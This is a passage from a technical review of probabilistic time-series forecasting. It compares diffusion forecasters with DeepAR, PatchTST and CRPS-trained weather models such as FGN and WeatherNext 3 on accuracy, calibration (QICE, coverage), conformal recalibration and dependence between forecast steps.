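RevIN cut TimeGrad's CRPS by 37% to 60% on the first six datasets and moved it ahead of PatchTST on five of them. The recurrent loop is the same with and without RevIN, so much of what looked like unavoidable error accumulation came from the scale of the inputs. The exact improvement is uncertain because the main benchmark gave TimeGrad 0.523 on ETTh1, not 0.867, but the score with RevIN, 0.344, is well below both.

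PatchTST still gives the better point forecasts. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, its absolute error is 0.391, compared with 0.433 for TimeGrad with RevIN, so TimeGrad's advantage in CRPS comes from predicting a distribution rather than a single value.

RevIN does not always help. It made TimeGrad worse on Traffic, perhaps because that dataset has little trend to remove, and nearly doubled CSDI's CRPS on Weather. On Electricity at 720 steps, CSDI with RevIN failed completely, with a CRPS of 25.8. At short horizons, no normalization method was consistently best, but omitting normalization could make forecasts much worse. TimeGrad's CRPS on Wikipedia was 0.997 without normalization and 0.277 with mean scaling.

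The recurrent flow improved just as much, and with RevIN it matched TimeGrad. At 720 steps, TimeGrad had the lower CRPS on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1, while the flow had the lower CRPS on ETTm2, Exchange, Weather and Traffic. A ranking of diffusion against other output distributions therefore means little unless all the models use suitable normalization.

Differences in context length can be just as misleading. Zhang and colleagues also tested large pretrained forecasters without retraining them, including TimesFM, which generates the future in sequence, and MOIRAI, which generates it all at once. They report that MOIRAI pulls ahead as the horizon grows, but MOIRAI had 5,000 past steps as input and TimesFM had 96. With those inputs, the absolute error averaged over the four ETT datasets rose from 0.17 at 24 steps to 0.36 at 720 steps for TimesFM, and from 0.17 to 0.29 for MOIRAI. When MOIRAI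 also had only 96 past steps, its error rose to 0.37 at 720 steps, about the same as TimesFM's.

### DeepAR against six diffusion models

Newer diffusion models do better at these horizons. *Parametric Prior Mapping Framework for Non-stationary Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepAR with six of them, using a context of 96 steps and a horizon of 192. D3VAE combines diffusion with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into random codes. The last row is Parametric Prior Mapping (PPM), the model the paper proposes.

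| CRPS | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.466 | 0.738 | 0.497 | 0.378 | 0.293 | 0.376 | 0.496 |
| TimeGrad | 0.636 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 0.644 | 0.362 | 0.405 | 0.694 |
| D3VAE | 0.548 | 1.098 | 0.519 | 0.818 | 0.427 | 0.449 | 0.504 |
| Diffusion-TS | 0.539 | 1.077 | 0.640 | 0.835 | 0.375 | 0.493 | 0.477 |
| TimeDiff | 0.457 | 0.508 | 0.466 | 0.313 | 0.304 | 0.744 | 0.774 |
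| TMDM | 0.468 | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.240 | 0.462 | 0.562 |
| NsDiff | 0.417 | 0.349 | 0.336 | 0.270 | 0.253 | 0.286 | 0.367 |
| PPM | 0.337 | 0.306 | 0.314 | 0.237 | 0.215 | 0.206 | 0.252 |

DeepAR beat TimeGrad and D3VAE on all seven datasets and Diffusion-TS on six. It had mixed results against TimeDiff and TMDM, and lost to NsDiff on all seven. The competing models ran with default settings, which may have hurt TimeGrad's results especially, because its performance depends heavily on normalization.

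PPM, which doesn't use diffusion, had the lowest CRPS on every dataset, 7% to 31% below the next best model. One small network turns the context into the means and standard deviations of a set of Gaussian variables. A second network maps each draw to a complete future in a single pass. The training loss is the squared error of the mean of 100 samples plus the log score of a density smoothed from those samples for each future value. On Traffic, PPM forecast 2 to 100 times as fast as leading diffusion models.

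The second network adds little to PPM's accuracy. When Li and colleagues used the Gaussian directly as the forecast, CRPS was 0.350 on ETTh1, 0.237 on ETTm2 and 0.266 on Traffic, lower than for any of the six diffusion models. On Traffic, the Gaussian accounts for 0.101 of PPM's 0.115 lead over NsDiff. DiffPTS, which learns a Gaussian first forecast and then refines it by diffusion, showed a similar pattern on Traffic. Replacing PPM's first network with iTransformer, a stronger point forecaster, lowered PPM's CRPS on Traffic from 0.252 to 0.231. An accurate mean and a variance that changes with the context seem to matter more for CRPS than a flexible distribution.

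The test covers only marginal forecasts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PPM doesn't model the joint distribution, and they suggest training on the energy or variogram score in future work. Their results show that CRPS and calibration can rank models differently. They measure calibration by the average gap between the share of outcomes that fall in each quantile interval and the share that should fall there. On Electricity, this gap was 3.8 percentage points for DeepAR and 7.6 for NsDiff, although NsDiff had the lower CRPS.

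### Accurate points, narrow distributions

Diffusion models' point forecasts are weak, and SimDiff is designed to improve them. Ding and colleagues use one Transformer as the denoiser, with no separate model for an initial forecast. In training, they standardize the context and the future, each by its own mean and standard deviation. To make a point forecast, they draw 100 sample paths, divide them into three or five groups, average each group and take the median of the averages. They repeat this about ten times with different groups and average the medians.

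In a comparison with 24 other models on nine datasets, SimDiff had the lowest mean squared error on six and the second lowest on the other three. The context length for each model was chosen on validation data.

| Mean squared error | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Electricity | Traffic | Weather | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGrad | 0.993 | 0.874 | 0.736 | 1.745 | 0.392 | 1.209 |
| CSDI | 0.497 | 0.529 | – | – | 0.356 | 1.066 |
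| TimeDiff | 0.407 | 0.336 | 0.193 | 0.564 | 0.311 | 0.896 |
| PatchTST | 0.405 | 0.337 | 0.147 | 0.385 | 0.302 | 1.017 |
| SimDiff | 0.394 | 0.322 | 0.145 | 0.383 | 0.299 | 0.880 |

SimDiff has closed the gap in point accuracy that TimeGrad and CSDI left. Its lead over PatchTST is small except on wind power, where it is 13%. It is also fast because it needs fewer than five denoising steps. It generated one 96-step path on ETTh1 in 0.22 milliseconds, compared with 67 milliseconds for CSDI and 295 for TimeGrad.

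However, the same experiments suggest that SimDiff's forecast distributions are much too narrow. If a forecast distribution is correct, one sample path should have about twice the squared error of the mean of many paths, because the path's own variation adds to that of the outcome. On ETTh1, SimDiff's error was 0.408 for a single path and 0.398 for the average. The samples therefore have a variance of about 0.01, but a calibrated forecast would need about 0.4. Their standard deviation is about a sixth of what it should be, and if the errors were Gaussian, 90% intervals would contain only about 20% of outcomes.

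Several of SimDiff's design choices could contribute. Like DiffDiff, it standardizes each training future by its own mean, which removes uncertainty about the average level. Using only a few denoising steps can narrow the spread further. SimDiff also trains on absolute error, so its denoiser learns the median of the clean value rather than the mean, which the theory behind diffusion sampling requires.

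## Are diffusion forecasts calibrated, and are they sharper?

Few studies measure the calibration or sharpness of diffusion forecasts directly, so neither question has a general answer yet. In a comparison by Besher and colleagues, TimeGrad's 95% intervals contained 94.6% of road-traffic measurements but only 56.4% of COVID-19 case counts. Most papers on diffusion forecasters rely on CRPS, which can improve while calibration gets worse.

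### What a lower CRPS can hide

The AR(1) series from the running example has a long-run standard deviation of 1, and its next value has a standard deviation of 0.6 once the last value is known. The table gives long-run results for five ways of forecasting the series.

| Forecast of the next value | Width of 90% interval | Outcomes inside | Miscalibration | Discrimination | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
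| Long-run distribution, ignoring the context | 3.29 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.564 |
| Correct distribution given only the value before last | 2.53 | 90% | 0 | 0.131 | 0.434 |
| Correct mean given the last value, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.99 | 59% | 0.027 | 0.226 | 0.366 |
| Correct mean given the last value, no spread | 0 | 0% | 0.140 | 0.226 | 0.479 |
| Correct distribution given the last value | 1.97 | 90% | 0 | 0.226 | 0.339 |

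The overconfident forecast in the third row has a 16% lower CRPS than the calibrated forecast in the second row. Its mean is more accurate, which more than makes up for intervals that miss 41% of outcomes.

The miscalibration and discrimination columns come from splitting the average score into three parts:

average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Much of the literature calls the first two terms reliability and resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives such a split for proper scores in general. The split requires two reference forecasts. One is the long-run distribution of outcomes, whose CRPS is the uncertainty term (0.564 here). The other is a recalibrated version of the original forecasts, which replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that follows forecasts like it. Miscalibration is how much recalibration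 would lower the CRPS. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts' CRPS is than that of the long-run distribution.

Sharpness has no separate term. A forecaster can always narrow its intervals, but discrimination increases only if the forecasts contain more information about the outcome.

It is difficult to decide which forecasts to group together, because a neural forecaster rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice. If each forecast forms its own group, its recalibrated version is just the single outcome that followed, and the entire CRPS counts as miscalibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) solves this with an ordering rule: if one forecast is shifted toward higher values than another, its recalibrated version must not be shifted toward lower values than the other's. This guarantees that none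 of the three parts is negative, which an older and widely used decomposition by Hersbach does not.

### The quantile interval coverage error

Diffusion papers that measure calibration separately often use the quantile interval coverage error, or QICE. The evaluator divides each forecast into ten intervals that should each contain 10% of outcomes, then counts the share r_m that actually falls in each interval:

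QICE = (1/10) · Σ |r_m − 0.1|

Papers usually give the result in percentage points. In the running example, different mistakes have the following effects.

| Forecast, if the truth has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6 | Outcomes inside the "90%" interval | QICE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.3 | 59% | 6.4 |
| Standard deviation 1.2 | 99.9% | 6.2 |
| Mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.6 | 86% | 3.9 |
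| Almost no spread around 1.2 | Almost 0% | 16 |

QICE does not show whether forecasts are too narrow or too wide, since halving and doubling the standard deviation give nearly the same value. It also does not measure sharpness, because always forecasting the long-run distribution would score zero, the best possible value.

*Non-stationary Diffusion For Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Ye, Xu and Gui, 2025), which introduced NsDiff, reports QICE for six diffusion models. The models forecast 192 steps (36 for influenza-like illness, ILI) from the previous 168, with 100 samples per forecast.

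| QICE | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Electricity | Exchange | ILI | Solar | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGrad | 6.7 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| CSDI | 3.1 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| TimeDiff | 14.9 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 15.4 |
| Diffusion-TS | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
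| TMDM | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| NsDiff | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 3.6 |

TimeDiff's QICE values are close to 16, the value for a forecast with no spread. If its forecasts were Gaussian with the right mean, a QICE of 14.9 would imply a standard deviation about a twentieth of the correct one. Yet TimeDiff had a lower CRPS than CSDI on seven of the nine datasets, so choosing between them by CRPS would usually have favored TimeDiff despite its almost meaningless intervals.

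NsDiff has the lowest QICE on every dataset except Solar. Its calibration errors are modest on the four ETT datasets. Its QICE of 1.5 on ETTh1 is what a Gaussian forecast would get if its standard deviation were about 15% too small. But on Electricity, Exchange, ILI and Solar, its QICE is about as large as that of a forecast whose standard deviation is wrong by a factor of two.

All six models use diffusion, so the table doesn't show how they compare with other forecasters.

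### Coverage beside other forecasters

Besher and colleagues report a diffusion model's interval coverage alongside that of autoregressive, quantile and Gaussian-process forecasters, which few studies do. The models forecast 24 hours of traffic at 963 sensors near San Francisco and 30 days of COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces. Each model produced 100 sample paths.

They also report the Winkler score, which combines width and coverage. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus, if the outcome falls outside the interval, 40 times its distance from the nearest endpoint. Lower scores are better, and the average width can't exceed the average score.

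| Forecaster | Traffic: coverage | Traffic: CRPS | Traffic: Winkler | COVID-19: coverage | COVID-19: CRPS | COVID-19: Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGrad | 94.6% | 0.0090 | 0.117 | 56.4% | 54.6 | 762 |
| DeepAR | 97.5% | 0.0157 | 0.196 | 82.4% | 48.3 | 489 |
| DeepNPTS | 86.0% | 0.0163 | 0.182 | 81.2% | 54.5 | 667 |
| LSTM, quantile regression | 92.8% | 0.0077 | 0.097 | 97.3% | 84.7 | 665 |
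| Transformer with masked flow | 80.0% | 0.0250 | 0.347 | 60.0% | 55.3 | 1,230 |
| Gaussian process | – | – | – | 100% | 499.1 | 7,381 |

(DeepNPTS is a neural forecaster that draws its samples from past values of the series, with learned probabilities.)

On Traffic, TimeGrad's coverage was close to 95%, and its Winkler score was well below DeepAR's, though quantile regression's was lower still. On COVID-19, 44% of outcomes fell outside TimeGrad's intervals, compared with fewer than 3% for quantile regression, yet TimeGrad's CRPS was 36% lower. The Gaussian process's intervals were too wide and contained every outcome. Because the Winkler score adds penalties only for misses, its score equals its average interval width, 7,381 cases. TimeGrad's average width can't have been more than 762.

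Besher and colleagues ran a small experiment and describe its results as illustrative. They trained each model once, with default settings, and forecast from a single date per dataset. The 23,112 traffic outcomes all come from the same day, so one unusual day could change every coverage figure.

*GAUDI* (2026) tests diffusion models on a related task, filling gaps in air-quality records. Nominal 90% intervals contained 63.0% of the missing values for an adapted CSDI and 52.9% for GAUDI's own model. Using only 20 samples may explain part of the shortfall. With the usual interpolation between samples, even a perfect forecaster's 90% intervals would contain only about 81% of outcomes with 20 samples, and about 88% with 100. Both models were still well below 81%.

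The other study is more favourable to diffusion. *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) estimates the true state of the power system from inconsistent hourly records, using 1,024 draws for each hour. The diffusion model's 90% intervals were 15.6% narrower than a Gaussian model's for a system of six zones, but only 2.0% narrower for 35 zones. One likely reason for the narrower intervals is that the Gaussian model uses the same covariance every hour, whereas the diffusion model can adapt it from hour to hour. The Gaussian model's coverage was close to the stated levels, while the diffusion model's was sometimes too high. The study reconciles data instead of forecasting, so the advantage may not carry over to forecasts.

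### How well calibrated are the alternatives?

Other neural forecasters can be badly calibrated. In *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026), DeepNPTS's 95% intervals contained only about 66% of outcomes. In the worst tenth of forecast windows, the intervals missed the outcome at every step of the horizon. *TinyCast* (2026) is a very small pretrained model that outputs quantiles, and its 80% intervals contained 68.0% of outcomes on the GIFT-Eval benchmark.

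The original DeepAR paper included calibration curves for sales data. Salinas and colleagues found that shuffling the samples at each time step, which destroys the dependence between steps, made calibration worse for totals over several weeks, so DeepAR's sample paths contained useful information about how errors persist from one step to the next. Diffusion papers rarely include this shuffling test.

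The most systematic evidence comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tested five large pretrained forecasters, none based on diffusion, on six datasets ranging from glucose readings to monthly patent counts. It compared each quantile level from 0.1 to 0.9 with the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile. The average gap was generally around 5 percentage points or less, except on the patent data, where every model was overconfident. These gaps are not on the same scale as QICE, since halving the correct standard deviation gives a gap of 9.9 but a QICE of 6.4. ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset, were less well calibrated and tended to be underconfident.

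Adler and colleagues also attached different output layers to the same pretrained networks. Quantiles, Student-t distributions and mixtures were about equally well calibrated, but Gaussian outputs were consistently under-confident, probably because a Gaussian has to widen everywhere to account for occasional large errors. For example, if errors have a standard deviation of 1 in 90% of cases and 5 in the rest, the best-fitting Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.84, and its 50% intervals contain 73% of outcomes. Diffusion can avoid this problem because it isn't limited to a Gaussian shape, but a Student-t output can too, and it needs only one network evaluation.

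Autoregressive models became overconfident when they had to feed predictions back in to forecast beyond the block of steps they could predict at once. In one method, which continues a separate forecast from each quantile, the share of outcomes inside the intervals was often at least 15 percentage points below the stated level when the blocks were 16 or 32 steps long. Feeding back random samples, as DeepAR and TimeGrad do, worked better. Models that predicted the whole horizon directly tended to be better calibrated, which is a reason to prefer whole-horizon diffusion to TimeGrad's loop, if the whole-horizon model's spread is accurate.

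### Why the spread goes wrong

Several parts of a diffusion forecaster can distort the spread of its forecasts. The sampler is the easiest to check. In the running example, a perfect denoiser sampled with ten deterministic steps produced "90%" intervals that contained only 85% of outcomes, and using more steps fixed this.

Guidance makes forecasts too wide if it treats an exactly observed value as if it had measurement error, as in the TSDiff example, and too narrow if the guidance term is too large. In the AR(1) example, doubling the correct term is equivalent to counting the last value of 1.5 as two independent pieces of evidence. The forecast then has a mean of 1.46 and a standard deviation of 0.47, instead of 1.2 and 0.6, and its 90% intervals contain only 76% of outcomes. Stronger guidance can therefore make individual samples look more consistent with the context while making the forecast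 probabilities less accurate.

A third cause is an endpoint with the wrong variance. TMDM starts from a variance of 1 regardless of the context. The 20-step schedule used for NsDiff leaves 82% of the signal variance, so with that schedule sampling only partly corrects the error. In the running example, even a perfect denoiser would produce samples with a standard deviation of 0.78 instead of 0.6, and the 90% intervals would contain 97% of outcomes. If the correct standard deviation rose to 2 in a turbulent period, the samples' standard deviation would be only 1.14, and the intervals would contain 65% of outcomes.

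Ye, Xu and Gui tested this on artificial series whose noise grows over time, so the test period is noisier than the training data. When the noise level grew linearly, NsDiff's QICE was 1.0 and TMDM's was 4.5, but NsDiff's CRPS was only 5% lower. When it grew quadratically, NsDiff's QICE was 1.3 and TMDM's was 11.4, and NsDiff's CRPS was 20% lower. Learning the variance alone does not always improve calibration. On ETTh1, a version of NsDiff that kept the learned variance but used a simpler noise schedule had a lower CRPS than the fixed-variance version (0.413 against 0.452) but a slightly higher QICE (3.2 against 2.8). QICE varied by about 0.7 to 0.8 between runs, so the two versions may be equally well calibrated.

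NsDiff's variance target can count predictable cycles as uncertainty. But Ye and colleagues acknowledge in the DiffPTS paper that NsDiff's QICE was competitive on ETTh2 and ILI, where they think its variance estimate works well.

### Uncertainty about the network itself

Like DeepAR, a diffusion model forecasts as if its trained weights were correct, so nothing makes its sample paths spread out when, say, an epidemic reaches a level that never occurred in training. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all come from the same network.

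A Gaussian process that maps contexts to forecasts gives wider forecasts for contexts farther from its data. Suppose the function has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.36, and the kernel is a squared exponential with a length scale of 1. The forecast's standard deviation is 0.61 if the function is known exactly at a context 0.1 away, and 1.17 if the nearest known context is 3 away. The kernel determines both how quickly the forecast widens and how wide it can become, so this widening doesn't guarantee calibration. A deep kernel can also fail to widen the forecast if its network maps an unfamiliar context close to a familiar one.

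Training several diffusion models and pooling their samples would add some of this missing uncertainty, but training would take several times as much computation. Approximate methods can produce intervals that contain far fewer outcomes than they should. Besher and colleagues included an LSTM with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during forecasting to approximate uncertainty about its weights. The model's 95% intervals contained 91.1% of the traffic outcomes but only 27.3% of the COVID-19 counts.

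### Repair after training

The simplest way to improve calibration is to multiply the forecast's spread by a factor chosen on held-out data. The 90% intervals in *TEMPER* (2026), which doesn't use diffusion, contained only 54.2% of outcomes. Widening them by half raised coverage to 79.2%, and doubling their width raised it to 91.7%. The test covered only two forecast dates, so the best factor might be different on other data.

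Conformal prediction replaces the guessed factor with a rule that has a guarantee. The basic version works as follows.

1. Train the forecaster on the earlier data and keep a later stretch for calibration.
2. Compute the absolute errors of its forecasts on the calibration stretch.
3. For 90% intervals and 99 calibration errors, take the 90th smallest.
4. Add this number to each new point forecast, and subtract it, to get the interval.

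If the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100. The forecaster's quality affects only the width of the interval, not this probability.

This version gives every forecast the same width. Conformalized quantile regression, one of the baselines in *EngressionTS* (2026), instead starts from predicted quantiles, which could come from a diffusion model's samples. It measures how far each calibration outcome fell outside its interval, counting outcomes inside as negative distances. It then shifts both ends of every new interval by the appropriate quantile of these distances, so the intervals keep the differences in width that the original model learned.

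Conformal coverage guarantees usually assume exchangeability, which time series often violate. If errors double after the calibration period, the conformal 90% intervals contain only 59% of outcomes. Conformal intervals can also be too wide. In the COVID-19 experiment, Besher and colleagues calibrated an LSTM on the last 90 days before the test, and its intervals contained every outcome but were 2,741 cases wide on average. An LSTM with simple intervals based on past errors had 99.4% coverage with an average width of no more than 677 cases.

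Adaptive methods relax the assumption by updating the interval after each outcome. One version changes the half-width q as follows:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η · (miss_t − 0.1)

Here miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. Each miss increases the interval's half-width by 0.9η, and each hit reduces it by 0.1η. Summing the updates over T forecasts shows that the average miss rate differs from 10% by exactly (q_{T+1} − q_1)/(ηT). If the half-width stays bounded, this difference shrinks to zero as T grows, even if the data are dependent or their distribution changes. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) also uses the size of each error, so the interval adjusts more after a large miss than after a small one.

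The guarantee applies to the long-run average, so an interval could miss 30% of outcomes in every turbulent month and almost none in calm ones. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) therefore also measures coverage over rolling windows of 100 forecasts. Feedback also arrives late at long horizons, because the result of a 30-day forecast is unknown for 30 days.

None of these repairs adds information. In the first table, the forecast based on the value before last is already calibrated, so recalibration would leave its CRPS at 0.434, even though a forecast based on the last value could reach 0.339. Conformal intervals also don't restore the shape of the distribution. If the next value will be either 2 or −2, a single interval that covers both also covers everything between them.

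These recalibration methods don't repair sample paths either. Suppose recalibration gives the right distribution for each of the two future steps in the AR(1) example, but the sample paths are drawn as if the steps were independent. The 90% interval for the two-step total would then contain only 81% of outcomes. Stretching the samples at each step without changing their order preserves the dependence between steps that the diffusion model learned, including any errors in that dependence.

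## Does training directly on the score work as well as denoising?

In global weather forecasting, networks trained directly on CRPS do at least as well as diffusion models on accuracy and calibration, and they need only one network evaluation per forecast step. They are weak at modelling how values at different places and times depend on each other, which an average CRPS does not measure. The two approaches have been tested most thoroughly in weather forecasting because weather services have relied on ensembles, or sets of possible futures, for about three decades.

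### Learning from two forecasts

The network takes the context and a list of random numbers, and outputs one possible future in a single pass. Running it M times with fresh random numbers gives M forecasts x_1, …, x_M. Training adjusts the weights to lower the "fair" CRPS:

fCRPS = (1/M) · Σ_m |x_m − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) · Σ_{m≠n} |x_m − x_n|

averaged over all places, variables and time steps. The first term draws every forecast towards the outcome. The second rewards forecasts for differing from one another, a division of labour that Si, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Autoregressive Energy Flows*, describe for a multivariate version of the loss. With the first term alone, the best strategy would be to ignore the random numbers and always output the median.

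The factor M − 1 makes the score fair. Replacing it with M gives the ordinary CRPS of a finite sample, which halves the spread term when there are two forecasts. In the running example, where the next value has a standard deviation of 0.6, a Gaussian forecaster trained that way would score best with a standard deviation of 0.23, and its 90% intervals would contain only 47% of outcomes. The fair score is best at 0.6, so training can aim for the right spread with only two forecasts at a time.

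With two forecasts, the formula gives a loss of zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise the distance from the outcome to the nearer forecast. For an outcome of 1.8, forecasts of 1.0 and 2.2 have a loss of 0, while 1.0 and 1.4 have a loss of 0.4. Widening the spread without limit would increase the average loss, because the network draws the two forecasts independently. If the spread were enormous, both would land on the same side of the outcome about half the time, usually far from it.

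In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out that if all forecasts but one equal the outcome exactly, the fair score does not penalize the remaining one, whatever its value. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic makes such ties more likely, so they train on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. With two forecasts, this mixture lowers the best standard deviation in the running example only from 0.60 to 0.57.

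### What the loss leaves open

The correct two-step AR(1) forecast has standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.77 and a correlation of 0.62 between steps. A network could match both marginal distributions exactly using a separate random number for each step, which would make the steps independent, or one random number for both, which would make them perfectly correlated. Because the marginals match, either version would have the same CRPS as the correct forecast. But the standard deviation of the two-step total would be 0.97 with independent steps and 1.37 with perfect correlation, instead of 1.24.

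A denoiser has less freedom to get the dependence between steps wrong, because its input includes noisy values at the other steps and its best estimate has to use them. A CRPS-trained network has to learn the dependence some other way. One option is a loss that scores many values together. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes how the energy score, for example, can treat a whole weather map as a single vector. But the energy score hardly changes when the correlations are wrong, as found earlier for large numbers of series.

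*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) combines fair CRPS with an energy score on the map's wave components. A transform splits the map into waves of different lengths, and the score compares the size and position of each wave separately. Each wave component sums values from the whole globe, so its distribution depends on how places vary together. The energy score also constrains forecasts that fair CRPS would leave unconstrained after an exact hit, so the model is trained without Lang and colleagues' mixture.

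### GenCast sets the mark for diffusion

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is built like TimeGrad on a much larger scale. It generates the global weather 12 hours ahead by denoising, conditioned on the two most recent states, and feeds each sample back in until the forecast reaches 15 days. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained it on 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

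GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS than ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The comparison used 50 forecasts from each system for dates in 2019. Many of GenCast's largest gains, of 10% to 30%, came in the first three to five days.

Weather forecasters usually check calibration with the spread-skill ratio, the typical standard deviation of the ensemble divided by the root mean squared error of its mean. It should be close to 1, and lower values mean that forecasts are too narrow. GenCast's ratio was usually close to 1, and its calibration was generally as good as ENS's or better. Price and colleagues caution that checking forecasts against a single best estimate of the weather favours narrow ensembles at short lead times, because that estimate has its own errors.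 Like coverage, the ratio is an average, so opposite errors on calm and stormy days can cancel out.

### FGN against GenCast

FGN, also from Google DeepMind, uses nearly the same kind of network as GenCast but trains on fair CRPS computed from two forecasts. Its random input is a single list of 32 numbers, which adjusts the same layers everywhere on the globe. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, suggest that this shared input is why FGN learns realistic dependence. Because only 32 numbers vary 87 million outputs, learning how places vary together may be the easiest way to get every local distribution right.

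On 2023 weather, FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets. Its spread-skill ratios were close to 1 at all lead times, while GenCast's calibration was slightly worse for the first five to seven days. FGN's CRPS was also 8.7% lower on average when each map was averaged over larger regions. Those regional scores depend on how the weather in different places varies together, so FGN improved on more than the marginal distributions that its training loss scores.

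The full FGN has other advantages over GenCast. It combines four separately trained networks, each about three times the size of GenCast's, and takes steps of 6 hours instead of 12. In the last stage of training, it fed up to eight of its own forecasts back in and learned from the resulting errors. Alet and colleagues removed these advantages to estimate the effect of the training method.

| Version of FGN | Targets with lower CRPS than GenCast | Average reduction in CRPS |
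|---|---|---|
| GenCast's size and time step, one network, trained on single steps | More than 90% | 2.7% |
| The same, also trained on its own forecasts | 99% | 4% |
| Full FGN | 99.9% | 6.5% |

FGN's advantage over GenCast falls from 6.5% to 4% when the two models match in size, time step and number of networks, and to 2.7% if FGN also skips training on its own forecasts. The smallest version of FGN still generally beat GenCast on regional averages, so FGN learned useful dependence from CRPS training without extra size or training on its own forecasts.

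FGN's clearer advantage is speed. It generates a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one of Google's TPU chips, eight times as fast as GenCast, even though its network is larger and it takes twice as many time steps. Using a single pass per step also makes it practical to train through several forecast steps, whereas a diffusion model would have to pass gradients through every denoising run.

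ECMWF also switched from denoising to training on a score. Its first machine-learned ensemble used diffusion, and AIFS-CRPS then used the mixed CRPS loss instead. Lang and colleagues found that AIFS-CRPS beat the physical ensemble on most upper-air variables, typically by 5% to 20%. Outside the tropics, its forecasts of some variables were too spread out, especially the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. They attribute this to the starting conditions, which ECMWF deliberately perturbs to give the physical model enough spread. AIFS-CRPS makes smaller errors and probably doesn't need such large perturbations. Training on a proper score therefore doesn't guarantee calibration if the inputs change between training and use.

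### Results from 2026

Google and ECMWF now both use CRPS training operationally. WeatherNext 3, the successor to Google's FGN-based model, trains on the CRPS of each place and time separately. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared it with ECMWF's AIFS ENS v2, which uses a related loss, from July 1 to August 11, 2026. For upper-air variables, WeatherNext 3's CRPS was about 10% lower in the first week of forecasts. The comparison covers only six weeks and includes no diffusion model.

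WeatherNext 3 also shows how the dependence between points can go wrong. Rasp and colleagues write that marginal training lets the model "cheat" on covariance to improve its scores at individual points. Single forecasts contain hexagonal patterns that follow the network's internal grid. In the forecasts for weather stations, one sample can be warmer than the ensemble average everywhere on the globe, then jump six hours later when the model draws new random numbers. Quantiles at each location are largely free of these faults. An energy company estimating demand in one city might not notice them, but a shared warm or cold error could distort the forecast range for a continent's total demand.

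CRPS training can also make the ensemble's spread too narrow, because it matches the spread to errors on the training data, and errors on new data are usually larger. WeatherNext 3 counters this with a form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. During training, the forecasts being compared have the same parts switched off, so the network can't rely on dropout to make them differ. In use, the parts are chosen separately for each forecast, which widens the ensemble. Even so, its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and size tended to have less spread than the previous model's, possibly because the larger network overfitted.

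*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), from the US weather agency NOAA, compares HRRRCast, a diffusion model that forecasts US weather on a 3-kilometre grid, with a separate model trained on CRPS. With ten forecasts each, the diffusion ensemble was consistently too narrow, while the CRPS-trained ensemble had a spread-error ratio closer to 1 for most variables. Both were too narrow for rainfall and radar reflectivity, which matter most in storm forecasting. Carpenter and colleagues still prefer diffusion because its storms are sharper and more coherent, but they report only spread for this comparison, with no joint score to test that advantage.

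The choice of loss may matter less than the rest of the design. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) reports that one general framework works with diffusion, CRPS training or stochastic interpolants, which are relatives of flow matching. The framework significantly outperformed both GenCast and ECMWF's physical system on most variables.

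### Denoising can also get dependence wrong

In principle, a diffusion loss constrains the dependence between forecast values, but a trained model can still fail to learn it. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight points on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead. At every lead time, the model had a better CRPS than random draws from past years but a worse variogram score, which evaluates differences between the points.

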